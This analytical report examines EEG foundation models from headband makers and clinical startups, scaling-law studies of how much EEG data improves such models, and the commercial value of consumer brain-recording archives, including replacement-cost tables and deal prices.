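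The closest published work to grouping people by their brain patterns is the age study by Banville and colleagues, which did not use a foundation model. They measured the strength of each brain rhythm and how the channels varied together, then predicted age with ridge regression, a simple method that gives each measurement a weight and keeps the weights small. They chose it because it was competitive with deep neural networks in an earlier benchmark. The study's two main datasets contain about 8,700 hours of recordings, roughly a sixth of what Interaxon reportedly used for its foundation model. The average error on sleep recordings was 7.6 years. If the foundation model cannot beat that on the same people, its extra data and computation have added little to age prediction.

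Interaxon also says developers can adapt the model to cognitive decline and mental health "without costly new datasets". Pretraining can reduce the number of labelled recordings developers need, but those recordings would still have to come from people whose diagnosis is known.

The most novel claim is that "translation layers" let Muse's model work with generative AI. This probably means that a small network converts the brain model's output into the kind of numbers that a language model uses to represent words. The language model could then draw on details of the EEG that do not appear in an ordinary sleep report. But a coach such as Enso doesn't need this. An app could give a standard language model a line of text such as "52 minutes of deep sleep, down from 70" and ask for advice, and a customer would find it hard to tell the difference. Interaxon says the foundation model powers the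 coach but does not explain how.

Descriptions of the model from outside the company add little independent evidence. Hanley and colleagues write that Muse has begun putting foundation models into its headbands, but they cite the company's own June announcement.

The company's language also varies with the audience. In that announcement it presented the Athena as a step towards "brain-based diagnostics", and its chief executive called it a "clinical-grade platform". But Muse's article on its sleep staging ends with a notice that the headband is not a medical device and is not intended to diagnose any disease. Co-founder Chris Aimone told IEEE Spectrum that understanding a brain requires a model with the complexity of one, and that "we're not doing that yet".

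### Emotiv's Large Brain Model

Emotiv calls its model Axon and describes it as a "universal EEG foundation model / Large Brain Model". According to 許, the company trained it on recordings from users of its higher-end devices. Emotiv links its data to more than 140 countries and 4,000 institutions, but doesn't say how many hours of recordings it holds or how many it used for training.

In *A New Era of Neurotechnology*, an open letter, Emotiv's chief executive claims that the company has "the world's largest dataset of EEG data from the brain" (Le, 2025). Interaxon makes much the same claim about its own dataset. Without a figure from Emotiv, nobody outside the two companies can determine which is larger.

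An hour of Emotiv's data may be more valuable than an hour of Interaxon's. Emotiv's headsets have more electrodes, and many of its customers are researchers, who often record people doing a known task. Those recordings could come with usable labels and would mostly be of people who are awake, whereas Interaxon's collection seems to consist largely of sleep recordings. But experiments tend to be short, and a researcher's volunteers may appear in the data only once.

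At the start of 2025, according to Le's letter, Emotiv's engineers had been concentrating on removing artifacts and combining datasets, and had cut training time by 25% by spreading the work across several machines. They had added recordings related to Alzheimer's disease and were working with larger medical datasets, so they were not relying only on customers' recordings. Training on several tasks at once had improved results for epilepsy and attention. Le also mentions "mixed performance outcomes" from an earlier method, EEG2Rep, which the team had since corrected. The letter includes no accuracy figures for this work.

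The engineers were also trying Mamba, an alternative to the transformer. A transformer compares every patch of a recording with every other patch, so a recording twice as long takes about four times as many comparisons. Mamba processes the patches in order and keeps a running summary, so a recording twice as long takes about twice the work. This is useful for EEG because recordings are long and the software may have to run on a phone. Le reports that Mamba was more accurate than EEG2Rep and needed less memory. Emotiv does not say whether it used either design for Axon.

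EEG2Rep is the part of Emotiv's research that outsiders can examine, because the researchers published a paper and their code. Navid Foumani, a Monash University doctoral student sponsored by Emotiv, led the work with colleagues from both organizations. Like LaBraM, EEG2Rep learns by filling in hidden parts of a recording. But it predicts the network's own numerical description of the missing parts instead of codes from a fixed table, as LaBraM does.

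Emotiv's article about the *EEG2Rep* paper (Duran, 2024) highlights a test on distracted driving. Eighteen people each spent 45 minutes in a driving simulator while phone calls, text messages, conversation and mental arithmetic interrupted them. The model had to recognise from the EEG when a driver was distracted. Emotiv's algorithm achieved 68% accuracy on these recordings in 2013, a researcher raised this to 72% in 2015, and EEG2Rep reached 80%.

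That is a clear improvement on the same data, but there are only 13.5 hours of EEG. The dataset also has the label problem that affects mental-state models generally. Drivers move their jaws when they talk and their eyes when they read a message, so a network could detect many of the distractions without using brain activity. Duran does not say whether the test drivers were separate from the training drivers, or what share of the time they were distracted, so it is hard to judge how good 80% is.

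The paper also reports better results than earlier methods on public datasets covering emotion, multitasking, epilepsy and stroke. EEG2Rep is respectable research, but it predates Axon and doesn't show what a much larger set of customers' recordings adds.

The name of Emotiv's model is easy to confuse with LaBraM, which is also short for "Large Brain Model". LaBraM is a separate academic project by Jiang and colleagues, so its scores don't show how well Emotiv's model performs. Some researchers also use "large brainwave foundation model" as a general term for the field.

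### Beacon Biosignals

Beacon Biosignals also records sleep at home with a headband, but its main customers are pharmaceutical companies. MIT News' *Beacon Biosignals is mapping the brain during sleep* reports that more than 40 clinical trials have used the device, for conditions including depression, schizophrenia, narcolepsy and Parkinson's disease. The company is using what it learns from these trials to build a foundation model.

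The drug trials give Beacon information that Interaxon mostly lacks about each participant's diagnosis, treatment and outcome. A developer can use this information as labels, and can look for changes in sleep that appear before a patient's symptoms improve or get worse. Trial staff can also show participants how to wear the headband. But trial participants are ill and carefully selected, so a model may learn less from them about healthy sleep.

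Beacon has also bought a company that tests more than 100,000 people a year for sleep apnoea at home. Jake Donoghue, Beacon's chief executive, says that if one of these patients developed Parkinson's disease years later, the old recording could reveal early signs. However, many home apnoea tests measure only breathing, pulse and blood oxygen, so the amount of EEG data the acquisition adds depends on how many of the patients wear Beacon's headband.

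The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared the headband through its 510(k) process, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The clearance covers the headband, not the foundation model, which Beacon was still building in May 2026. Donoghue told MIT News that the dataset that will transform brain health "doesn't exist yet", but he believes Beacon is creating it. The company has not said how many hours of data it has.

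### Piramidal

The press often mentions Piramidal's model alongside those of the headband companies because it has the most impressive result, though Piramidal does not make a wearable. The startup is developing software for intensive care units, where patients can have seizures with no visible signs. Staff at the Cleveland Clinic currently check patients' EEG recordings every hour or two. A technologist may need two hours to review a full day of EEG, which the software can read in seconds.

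Piramidal's reported training data has grown quickly. The American Hospital Association's article *4 Takeaways on Cleveland Clinic’s New AI Co-Pilot for Brain ICU Care* cites the chief executive's 2025 figure of nearly a million hours from thousands of patients. The recordings came from public datasets, the Cleveland Clinic and other partners. In November 2026, 許 reported more than 4 million hours. Piramidal may have obtained many more recordings in between, or the later figure may reflect a different way of counting.

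Expert labels were also important. According to Cleveland Clinic's *Harnessing AI to Bring Real-Time EEG Interpretation to the ICU* (2026), developers trained the model on publicly available EEG, then fine-tuned it on the hospital's recordings. Three senior EEG readers and three physicians had annotated thousands of hours of those recordings, agreeing on when each seizure began and where in the brain it occurred.

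The hospital then tested the model on past recordings and reported about 90% sensitivity, meaning that the model detected nine out of ten seizures, and about 90% specificity. Specificity is the share of seizure-free periods that a detector correctly leaves unflagged. But Cleveland Clinic says this figure means that nine out of ten events flagged as seizures were real, which is normally called precision.

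The difference between specificity and precision is large when seizures are rare. Suppose ten of the 2,880 half-minute windows in a day contain a seizure, and the detector finds nine of them. With a specificity of 90%, it would raise 287 false alarms, and only 3% of its alarms would be right. With a precision of 90%, it would raise one false alarm. If the hospital's explanation is correct, the result is much better than a reader would infer from the word "specificity".

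Precision also depends on how common seizures are in the test recordings, and the hospital does not give the number of patients or seizures. If the test included unusually many seizures, a greater share of alarms would be false on an ordinary ward. The 90% figures cover only finding and locating seizures, and the hospital was still checking how well the model recognises other patterns. A trial on live patients would be stronger evidence than a test on old recordings.

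None of this is evidence that a consumer headband can detect seizures. Piramidal's model works with full hospital EEG, while a Muse headband could miss a seizure that stays in a part of the brain far from its electrodes. Four electrodes were enough to detect seizures in the BrainCodes tests, but they were spread evenly over the head. Seizures are also much rarer among people who buy a headband to sleep better than among hospital patients, so a far larger share of the same detector's alarms would be false. To test a headband, researchers would need to put it on patients during hospital monitoring and compare its alarms with the seizures on the full EEG.

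## How much a model gains from more hours of EEG

Interaxon has reportedly trained on about 50,000 of its 16.7 million hours of recordings. Any gain from training on the rest would depend on how quickly accuracy rises with the amount of data and on what kind of data the company adds.

### Scaling laws

Researchers often describe the effect of data with a scaling law, a formula that they fit to the errors of models trained on different amounts of it. A common form is

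error = a·N^(−b) + c

where N is the amount of training data. The constant c is the error that would remain even with unlimited data, for example because some of the labels are wrong. The rest of the error shrinks as N grows. Its size depends on a, and the speed at which it shrinks depends on b.

Suppose a model trained on 100 hours of EEG has an error rate of 60%, c is 20% and b is 0.3. More data can then lower the error rate by at most 40 percentage points. Each tenfold increase in hours roughly halves this removable error, because 10^(−0.3) is about 0.5.

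| Hours | Removable error (points) | Total error | Gain from the last tenfold increase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40 | 60% | – |
| 1,000 | 20 | 40% | 20 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 30% | 10 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 25% | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.5 | 22.5% | 2.5 |
| 10,000,000 | 1.3 | 21.3% | 1.3 |

The first tenfold increase adds 900 hours of data and removes 20 points of error, while the last adds 9 million hours and removes little more than one point. With a smaller exponent b, error would fall even more slowly. If b were 0.1, each tenfold increase would remove only about a fifth of the remaining removable error.

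Performance has saturated when more data barely improves it. Sleep staging is likely to saturate early because human scorers disagree with each other, which keeps c (the error that more data can't remove) high.

### Hours, people, devices and tasks

The formula unrealistically treats every hour as equally useful. A year of nights from one customer adds up to about as many hours as one night from each of 365 customers, but those hours contain much less information about how people differ. Recordings from other devices would add new electrode positions and kinds of noise, and recordings of other tasks would add brain states that rarely occur at night.

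Mauricio, Lopes and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for EEG Decoding*, compared the value of more people with that of longer recordings. They trained five networks on four public datasets, one for imagined movement, one for sleep staging and two for recognising abnormal clinical EEG. They varied both the number of people and the number of windows from each person, and always tested the networks on other people. Their formula has a separate term for each kind of growth:

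error = A·T^(−α) + B·P^(−β) + c

Here T is the number of windows per person and P is the number of people. If each term contributes 10 points of error, longer recordings can remove only the 10 points from the T term, and reducing the other 10 requires more people.

The researchers fitted the formula using up to half of the people in each dataset, then used it to predict the test loss after training on three-quarters or all of them. The typical prediction error was below 0.1 for 17 of the 20 combinations of network and dataset. But the exponents varied widely between combinations, so there is no single scaling law for EEG that a company could use.

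For sleep staging, about 35 people with two to three hours of data each gave more than 85% of the improvement available in the dataset. For detecting abnormal EEG, 930 to 970 people with one to four minutes each gave at least 90% of the available improvement. The number of people mattered more than the amount of data per person in the two clinical datasets, but the reverse was true for most networks in the sleep dataset.

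Mauricio and colleagues also tested one of the networks with the total number of windows fixed, varying only how many people the windows came from. For sleep, for instance, they compared two people with 700 windows each and 14 people with 100 each. The number of people usually made little difference, except with the smallest amount of imagined-movement data, where five people with 72 windows each gave worse results than 12 people with 30 each. They recommend giving priority to recruiting more people, and suggest that one night per person may be enough for sleep staging.

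Those experiments used labelled data for one task at a time, from no more than about 2,000 people. They are therefore only a rough guide to pretraining, where developers hope that unlabelled recordings will help with many tasks at once.

### *LaBraM at Scale*

The most extensive test of pretraining data is *LaBraM at Scale* (2026), by researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Fudan University and Microsoft Research Asia. They kept LaBraM's basic design and its task of predicting hidden codes, but used far more data and larger networks.

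The researchers put together three collections. Quark has 25,067 hours from nine datasets, and 94% of it comes from one American hospital. Atom has 49,628 hours from 521 datasets, which include many laboratory experiments and sleep studies. Molecule has 79,910 hours from 505 datasets. Most of its extra hours come from one set of intensive-care recordings.

They pretrained ten networks, ranging from 5.8 million to 1.97 billion parameters, and tested them on 23 tasks, including sleep staging, emotion, imagined movement and clinical diagnosis. For each task, they fine-tuned the networks with at most 40 labelled windows per person in each category. The table gives the average balanced accuracy of the last version of each network they tested.

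| Parameters | Quark (25,067 hours) | Atom (49,628 hours) | Molecule (79,910 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.8 million | 52.9% | 54.7% | 55.3% |
| 46 million | 53.5% | 57.1% | 56.7% |
| 369 million | 54.5% | 57.4% | 58.0% |
| 1.97 billion | 57.2% | Not trained | Not trained |

The headline result, 59.05%, is higher than any score in the table. It comes from an earlier saved version of the 46-million-parameter Atom network and is 3.61 points above the best existing model, the larger version of REVE. The researchers chose that version because it scored highest on these same 23 tasks, so 59.05% is probably too high. By the end of training, the network led REVE by only 1.6 points.

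Some of the test datasets also come from sources that the researchers used for pretraining. On the nine tasks with no known overlap, the largest Molecule network scored 61.0%, compared with 57.9% for the best earlier models, so overlap alone does not seem to explain the improvement.

More hours explain only a small part of the improvement. The smallest network is the same size as the public version of LaBraM, which Jiang and colleagues pretrained on about 2,500 hours. A network of this size scored 44.7% with no pretraining, the public LaBraM scored 53.4%, and the version pretrained on Molecule scored 55.3%. The first 2,500 hours added 8.7 points, and 77,000 more added only about 2. The comparison is rough because the researchers also changed how they prepared the data, but it fits the pattern of a scaling law.

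Larger networks and EEG collections gave foundation models a clearer lead over small networks trained from scratch. The 46-million-parameter Atom network and the 369-million-parameter Molecule network each beat the better of two small networks, EEGNet and EEGConformer, on 16 of the 23 tasks. No earlier foundation model did so on more than 12. The limit on labelled windows probably favoured the pretrained models, because small networks have to learn everything from those windows. Atom still lost to the better small network on two of the three imagined-movement tasks and tied on the third.

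The gains were much smaller with linear probing, which leaves the pretrained network unchanged. The best score was 54.3%, from the 1.97-billion-parameter network trained on Quark, only 1.2 points above CodeBrain, an earlier 13.6-million-parameter model pretrained on about 9,200 hours of data. For the two smallest network sizes, scores fell slightly from Quark to Atom and again from Atom to Molecule. A company that wants to run one frozen model for every feature in its app may gain little from pretraining on more of its archive.

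The researchers also connected their frozen networks to language models of six sizes. The best combination scored 50.5% across the 23 tasks, and larger language models did not consistently improve the results. Companies that want to link brain data to a chatbot are therefore unlikely to make up for a weak EEG model by using a bigger language model.

### When more hours stop helping

To study the effect of hours more directly, the researchers pretrained networks on random shares of Atom and Molecule. These are the average scores after fine-tuning:

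| Share of the collection | Atom, 5.8 million parameters | Atom, 46 million parameters | Molecule, 5.8 million parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54.5% | 55.0% | 55.6% |
| 20% | 53.4% | 55.3% | 56.4% |
| 50% | 56.0% | 57.2% | 56.2% |
| 100% | 54.7% | 57.1% | 55.3% |

The smallest network did worse with all of either collection than with half of it. The 46-million-parameter network improved up to half of Atom and then levelled off. An ordinary scaling law cannot describe a decline, so the researchers fitted a curve that rises to a peak and then falls. It puts the peak near 22,000 hours for the smallest network and near 40,000 for the 46-million-parameter one. The fitted relation is

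hours at the peak ≈ 22,100 × (parameters / 5.8 million)^0.292

According to this formula, a network with eight times as many parameters can make use of about 1.8 times as much data.

The evidence that larger networks can use more data is stronger than the evidence for the exact positions of the peaks. The researchers fitted the curve to only 12 scores and decided in advance that the second peak had to lie between about 25,000 and 50,000 hours. They also gave less weight to the smallest network's result with 20% of Atom, which was lower than its result with 10%. That drop suggests that differences of about a point can arise by chance.

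The decline may also come from too much training rather than too much data. Every network went through its data 50 times, so one with a larger share of the data also received more updates. *LaBraM at Scale* gives clear evidence that long training can do harm. Between the 30th and 50th passes through Atom, the 46-million-parameter network's pretraining loss fell from 6.214 to 6.079 as it got better at predicting hidden codes, but its average score on the 23 tasks fell from 59.05% to 57.07%. The network of the same size trained on Molecule also lost about two points and did worse on 16 of the tasks.

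One possible explanation is that the codes also describe noise and other details that are useless for the tasks. Late in training, a network may improve mainly at predicting those details. A headband company therefore can't tell when to stop pretraining from unlabelled recordings alone, and also needs labelled test data for the features it wants to build.

### Variety can replace hours

The source of the recordings seems to matter at least as much as how many hours there are. Both network sizes tested scored higher when trained on a tenth of Atom, about 5,000 hours, than on all 25,067 hours of Quark. When trained on half of Atom, both scored higher than REVE, which was trained on 61,415 hours. The researchers suggest that variety is the reason, since Atom draws on 521 datasets, REVE on 92 and Quark on nine. Lu and colleagues had also found that models pretrained on more datasets tended to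 rank higher with linear probing.

Some of Atom's advantage may come from its overlap with the test datasets. On the nine tasks with no known overlap, the 46-million-parameter network averages about the same when trained on a tenth of Atom (58.9%) as on all of Quark (58.7%), although the tenth of Atom contains only a fifth as many hours.

Adding a large amount of similar data can improve scores very little. Molecule has 30,000 more hours of EEG than Atom, and about 89% of the increase comes from one dataset of patients in intensive care after cardiac arrest. Moving from Atom to Molecule changed scores by −0.4 to +0.7 points, depending on network size.

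### Studies that found no limit

Other researchers have seen steady improvement as they added data. BrainRVQ, another EEG foundation model, was still improving at 9,000 hours of pretraining data. In Marquardt and colleagues' silent reading experiment, accuracy rose by a similar amount each time the data doubled, up to about 49 hours from one person.

Dou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming foundation model with invariance-oriented pre-training for broad-spectrum EEG analysis*, pretrained their model, INCEPT, on seven different shares of about 11,000 hours of hospital EEG. They then fine-tuned it to recognise depression in one dataset and nine emotional categories in another. Performance generally improved with more data, but the gains shrank, which they describe as partial saturation.

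These results are compatible with *LaBraM at Scale* because 9,000 and 11,000 hours are both well below the 22,000 hours at which the smallest LaBraM network peaked. INCEPT is also larger than that network, with 86 million parameters. If the fitted relation applied to INCEPT, its peak would be at about 48,000 hours, so its gains would have slowed but not turned into a decline.

The silent-reading experiment is at the very start of the curve. In the worked example above, each doubling brings about 19% less improvement than the one before, a decline that would be easy to miss in a noisy experiment with only a few doublings. The silent-reading experiment also used labelled data from a single person, and its task was extremely hard. Mauricio and colleagues mention an earlier study of a similar task, recognising images from brain signals, in which more data per person may have mattered more than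 additional people.

How soon extra hours stop helping also depends on how closely the new task resembles the pretraining data. More hours clearly improved INCEPT's results on emotions but only modestly improved them on depression. Dou and colleagues point out that the depression recordings used the same electrode layout as the hospital data, so the model may have learned most of what it needed from a small share of that data.

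A better training method can improve accuracy more than a larger model does. INCEPT is trained to fill in hidden parts of a recording and to produce similar descriptions of different parts of the same recording. On the emotion dataset, adding the second task raised balanced accuracy by 22% (in relative terms), while increasing the model from 86 million to 202 million parameters raised it by about 3%.

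### From public datasets to consumer archives

A Muse headband records four channels, so each second of its EEG makes four one-second patches. The 50,000 hours that Interaxon reportedly used contain 720 million patches, and its full archive of 16.7 million hours contains about 240 billion. Molecule has 35.2 million windows with a target of 256 patches each, or roughly 9 billion in total. Measured in patches, Interaxon's training set is less than a tenth the size of Molecule, and its archive is about 27 times as large as Molecule.

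No public result shows how performance changes over that range, mainly because researchers do not have the data. *LaBraM at Scale* tried to collect as many public EEG datasets as possible and ended up with about 92,000 hours before removing poor recordings. Interaxon has about 180 times as many hours. SleepFM and Piramidal's model draw on larger collections than Molecule, but training a single model on one large collection does not show how much each additional hour contributed.

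The published formulas give unrealistic results when extended to 16.7 million hours of EEG. For 50,000 hours, the fitted relation gives a network of about 95 million parameters, which is reasonable. For 16.7 million hours, it gives about 40 quadrillion, tens of thousands of times as many as a trillion-parameter language model has. The relation is based on two sizes of network, so it cannot predict what happens with hundreds of times more data.

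Few-channel recordings also played a very small part in these experiments. Only 2.6% of the Molecule windows had fewer than eight channels, and the researchers gave these a quarter of the normal weight in training, or an eighth if they also had minor quality problems. Under the same rule, 50,000 hours of Muse recordings would count as at most 12,500. The rule does not show that headband data is useless. It may be sensible for a general model that has better recordings available, but a company building a model for its own headband would have no reason to apply it.

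Gains from more headband data will probably level off early, because the data comes from the same four positions on the head, most of it is probably sleep, and frequent users contribute a large share. Quark suggests that narrow data can limit the benefit of more hours. Its smallest network, trained on 25,067 hours, scored slightly lower than the public LaBraM, which was trained on a tenth as many hours from about 20 datasets. The INCEPT results also suggest that a model needs less data when it is used with the same electrode layout it was trained on.

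Of the tests in *LaBraM at Scale*, sleep staging from two channels most resembles a headband's main job. All ten networks scored between 74.3% and 76.7% on it, with no clear benefit from larger EEG collections, and the public LaBraM scored 74.8%. A network the same size as LaBraM scored 67.4% without pretraining, so pretraining helped, but a few thousand hours of EEG were enough.

The main argument for using more of the archive is that it covers many people. Muse reports over 500,000 members, while REVE's pretraining data came from about 24,000 people. If people differ in ways that matter to a task, such as how their brains age, data from more people could keep improving the model long after more hours from the same people had stopped helping. The limited range of devices is also less of a problem for a company whose model only has to work with its own headband.

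The archive also has many nights from the same people, which public collections mostly lack. These would help little with scoring a single night, but they could help a model detect a gradual decline or the effect of a new medicine if the developers knew what had happened to some of those people.

For sleep staging, training on the full archive would probably add little. It has a better chance of improving models of ageing or long-term change, although no published experiment has tested this with headband data. Even for those models, a company may not need every hour. One average night of 7.6 hours from each of Muse's 500,000 members would total 3.8 million hours, less than a quarter of the archive. Choosing recordings from as many customers as possible could therefore bring much of the benefit with much less computation.

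## What the data is worth commercially

A headband company pays very little for its recordings. Customers buy the device and put it on themselves, so the main costs of the recordings are storage and processing. The company's income from them is harder to establish, because most of it is indirect and companies rarely report it separately.

### How recordings can earn money

Companies most often use the data to improve their own products. The National Education Policy Center, an American research centre, describes Muse's EEG database as an asset the company can use to create later products. Interaxon, which makes Muse, trained its sleep-staging algorithm on Muse recordings and advertises the algorithm's accuracy. It has not said how many extra headbands or subscriptions it has sold as a result. If 10,000 customers kept paying $50 a year because of a better model, for example, the company would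 bring in $500,000 a year from them.

A company can also sell services to drug developers, as Beacon Biosignals does. According to MIT News, its software measures how treatments affect patients' sleep and helps select groups of patients for trials. Each trial can bring in revenue and training data for Beacon's foundation model. But drug companies usually own their trial data, so Beacon's right to reuse a recording depends on its contracts.

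Academic researchers are another group of customers. Emotiv sells them headsets, and Abou Jaoude and colleagues describe an open citizen-science platform built around the Muse headband. Such projects could also supply labelled recordings.

Wilkins reports in *Out Of Mind* that Neurable is offering its headphone technology under license to makers of consumer goods, which lets it earn money from their products. The recordings Neurable gathered while developing the headphones therefore contributed to what it now licenses. No comparable deal is documented for Interaxon's or Emotiv's foundation model.

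A trained model may also be easier to sell abroad than the recordings it was trained on. Hunterbrook's *BrainCo*, a 2025 investigation of the Chinese headband maker, quotes a 2019 article based on an interview with the company's founder. The article said that EEG data could not cross borders but that models trained on the data could. That passage disappeared from the article after Hunterbrook contacted BrainCo.

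The remaining options are to sell or license the recordings, use them to attract investors, or sell the whole company. There are documented cases of investment and acquisition, but not of a consumer company selling its customers' EEG.

### What the privacy policies allow

Bradbury reports that only six of the 57 companies Science reviewed explicitly said they would not sell users' brain data. More than two-thirds allowed the data to pass to a company that acquired them. Eleven had privacy policies that covered only visitors to their websites, and four had no privacy policy.

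A policy that permits a sale is not evidence that one took place. Of the other 51 companies, 15 had no policy covering the people who use their devices, and 36 had one that did not explicitly rule out a sale. Some of the 36 may never have considered selling recordings. Clauses about acquisitions are common in privacy policies of all kinds, because a company's buyer normally wants its customer accounts as well as the rest of the business.

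Earlier work found similarly broad permissions. The Neurorights Foundation's *Safeguarding Brain Data* reviewed 30 consumer neurotechnology companies in 2024, and Tech Times UK reports that 29 of them appeared to have access to their customers' neural data. More recently, the Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit that campaigns for open data, bought and tried five consumer devices. The devices' terms included implicit consent to secondary uses such as training AI models. Under one device's terms, the company might share data with insurers or law enforcement.

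A company also has a commercial reason to keep its recordings to itself. A buyer with a copy can train a competing model, and the seller can't easily get the copy back. If the company instead sells a service based on the data, it can charge for each new customer or trial.

### What it would cost to record the same hours again

Consumer EEG data has no public price. One way to estimate its value is by replacement cost, the amount a competitor would have to spend to record a similar collection. Conduit, a San Francisco startup trying to turn brain activity into text, is the best-documented example of paying for brain recordings on a large scale.

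Tom's Hardware's *Basement AI lab captures 10,000 hours of brain scans* reports that Conduit collected about 10,000 hours of brain data from thousands of people in six months. Participants spoke or typed to a chatbot in small booths for two hours at a time. They wore custom four-pound (1.8 kg) headsets that combined EEG with fNIRS and other sensors. Their spoken and typed words, matched in time to the brain signals, served as labels.

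Conduit kept its booths open 20 hours a day. Its booking system varied the price of each session and overbooked to make up for no-shows. Conduit's staff discussed the project on the forum Hacker News, in a thread copied by the site frontpage. They recruited participants through job advertisements, fliers and emails to students, and paid some participants to refer friends. Advertising on Google, Facebook and Instagram hardly worked.

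Between May and October, Conduit cut the cost of recording each additional usable hour by about 40%. Much of the saving probably came from wasting fewer sessions. New software detected corrupted recordings while the participant was still in the booth, and the share of hours that were usable rose from 58–64% to 90–95%. If each hour in the booth cost the same as before, that increase alone would cut the cost of a usable hour by about a third.

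Conduit has given the percentage but not the price in dollars, which can only be roughly estimated. Four of its seven team members collected data, and at 40 hours a week for six months they would have worked about 4,200 hours. If the team was that size throughout, each staff hour produced about 2.4 hours of recordings. If a staff hour costs $50, a participant earns $25 an hour, and rent, equipment and recruitment add $5 per recording hour, the total is about $51 per recording hour. The whole collection would then have cost around $500,000, not counting the engineers.

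This estimate depends heavily on the assumed wages, so a range of $25 to $100 per hour is safer. But even $25 is probably too high for the kind of data Interaxon holds, because most of it seems to come from people asleep at home, who need no booth or supervisor.

A competitor could lend people headbands and pay them $10 a night to wear them. At 7.6 hours a night, the payment comes to $1.32 per hour of recording. A $474 headband that lasts 100 nights adds another $0.62. Doubling the total to allow for postage, staff and failed recordings gives about $4 per hour.

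| Assumed cost per hour | Kind of recording | 50,000 hours | 16.7 million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | Sleep at home with a borrowed headband | $200,000 | $67 million |
| $25 | Supervised sessions with cheap labour | $1.25 million | $418 million |
| $50 | Supervised sessions at roughly Conduit's estimated cost | $2.5 million | $835 million |
| $100 | Supervised sessions with costlier equipment or recruitment | $5 million | $1.67 billion |

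At any of these prices, a well-funded startup could afford the 50,000 hours of data that Interaxon reportedly trained on. Conduit's staff expected to need 50,000 to 70,000 hours for their product and thought they could collect them within months. The much larger sums in the last column are for all of Interaxon's recordings, most of which have no known role in its foundation model.

### Why the full archive is worth less than its replacement cost

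Replacement cost is a sensible estimate of value only if someone would pay to replace the whole collection, which is very unlikely for 16.7 million hours of headband data. Accuracy gains shrink as a collection grows, so a competitor could collect a small fraction as much. At $4 per hour, 500,000 hours would cost $2 million, instead of $67 million for all of it, and would still be ten times what Interaxon reportedly used.

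Conduit's price also includes labels, which most headband recordings lack. If an expert charges $50 an hour and takes two hours to score an eight-hour night, labelling adds $12.50 to the cost of each recorded hour. Labelling 50,000 hours of sleep would then cost $625,000, about three times as much as recording them at home. A buyer who wanted labelled data would have to deduct that expense from their offer for unlabelled nights.

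Developers can also start from public data. The collection behind *LaBraM at Scale* began with about 92,000 hours from public datasets. PulseAugur's *NeuroAtlas benchmark challenges foundation models for EEG and BCIs* describes a newer test collection of 42 datasets with over 260,000 hours, covering epilepsy, sleep and brain age. Some research datasets restrict commercial use, and few of their recordings come from headbands, but public data still reduces how much private data a developer needs to buy or record.

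A buyer would also want a discount for legal risk. Open Forum's *Your brain for sale* reports that Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete one customer's data. A large archive contains recordings from many customers who might object to a new use.

### What investors and buyers have paid

Deal prices provide a check on these estimates, although investors and buyers pay for much more than recordings. The Centre for Future Generations found that consumer neurotechnology receives far more funding than it earns in revenue. High valuations therefore mostly reflect hopes for future sales.

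The available figures vary in quality. Interaxon's figures come from *InteraXon (Muse)*, a page by the industry tracker BCI.INTEL that cites no sources. The page also reports that the company has clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which seems to conflict with Muse's own notice that its headband is not a medical device. Hunterbrook attributes BrainCo's valuation to Bloomberg. Gullapalli (2025), in *Firefly Neuroscience acquires Evoke Neuroscience to expand commercial footprint*, gives the price of the one acquisition here in which the buyer named EEG records as an asset. The buyer's market value comes from Startupim's *Firefly Neuroscience*, an undated listing that mentions events up to March 2026.

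| Company | Reported figure | What the money pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Interaxon | $41 million raised in total | Headbands, apps and research |
| Beacon Biosignals | $97 million raised in November 2025 | Trial services, an FDA-cleared headband and home sleep testing |
| BrainCo | $1.3 billion valuation in 2025 | Headbands, artificial limbs and robot hands |
| Evoke Neuroscience | $6 million purchase price in 2025 | EEG records, patents, customers and sales |
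| Firefly Neuroscience | $11.8 million market value | The whole company, including Evoke |

Money raised is not the same as a valuation, because investors usually buy only part of a company. Emotiv is not in the table because there is no reliable public figure for it.

If BCI.INTEL is roughly right, Interaxon's annual revenue is about $5.8 million. Recreating its archive at $50 per hour would cost 144 times that revenue and 20 times everything the company has raised. No investor seems to have valued the archive at near that much. The $67 million estimate for home recordings is lower but still exceeds Interaxon's reported funding.

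BrainCo's valuation is much higher, but it is poor evidence of what brain data is worth because the company also makes prosthetic hands and knees and supplies hands for humanoid robots. Constantin (2026) notes in *China's BrainCo bets brain tech is a headband, not surgery* that wearables are easier to scale than brain implants, which may be part of BrainCo's appeal to investors. According to Hunterbrook, provincial government funds have put tens of millions of dollars into BrainCo, so political goals may also have influenced its funding.

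It is also unclear how much EEG data BrainCo has. Its executives have talked about building the world's largest EEG database, but when Hunterbrook asked about customers' privacy, a spokesperson said the app deletes EEG data after each use. According to its privacy policy, BrainCo does collect such data, though a former executive said it wasn't collecting much. An investor would need to find out which account is true before valuing the recordings.

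Beacon's funding is better evidence of the value of continuing access to patients than of the value of an old archive, which doesn't supply new ones. The company raised the $97 million to speed up the expansion that began with its 2025 purchase of a home sleep-testing firm.

Firefly Neuroscience's purchase of Evoke comes closest to putting a price on stored recordings. Firefly, an American company that makes EEG analysis software, paid $6 million, half in cash and half in shares, and said the deal would help it build a foundation model of the brain. Gullapalli says the acquisition brought in more than 180,000 standardised EEG records. But GuruFocus' *Firefly Neuroscience achieves multifold database IP portfolio and commercial footprint expansion* gives 180,000 as Firefly's total after the deal doubled its collection, which suggests that Evoke contributed about 90,000.

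If the entire price had been for those 90,000 records, each would have cost about $67. At half an hour per record, that would be $133 per hour, above the highest price in the replacement-cost table. But the real price of the data must have been lower, because Firefly also gained about 18 patents and more than 50 commercial users. The records are also more like Conduit's recordings than like a night of headband data. They include event-related potentials, the brain's responses to events such as a sound, so they come with information about what the person was hearing or doing.

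Firefly agreed to pay up to $500,000 more in shares if Evoke reached $3 million in annualised revenue within three years. This bonus depends on sales and would not increase if the records proved unusually useful for training. The stock market does not value the combined collection highly either. All of Firefly, including its software and patents, is worth $11.8 million, or about $66 per record, although the company has raised $82.6 million over the years.

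Large technology companies have also put money into the field. The Centre for Future Generations' *Brain-sensing wearables surge into regulatory grey zone, new analysis warns* cites Meta's purchase of CTRL-Labs and Samsung's investment in neural wristbands. CTRL-Labs built a wristband that reads electrical signals from arm muscles, so its purchase doesn't indicate what an EEG archive would sell for.

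### Market forecasts for 2034

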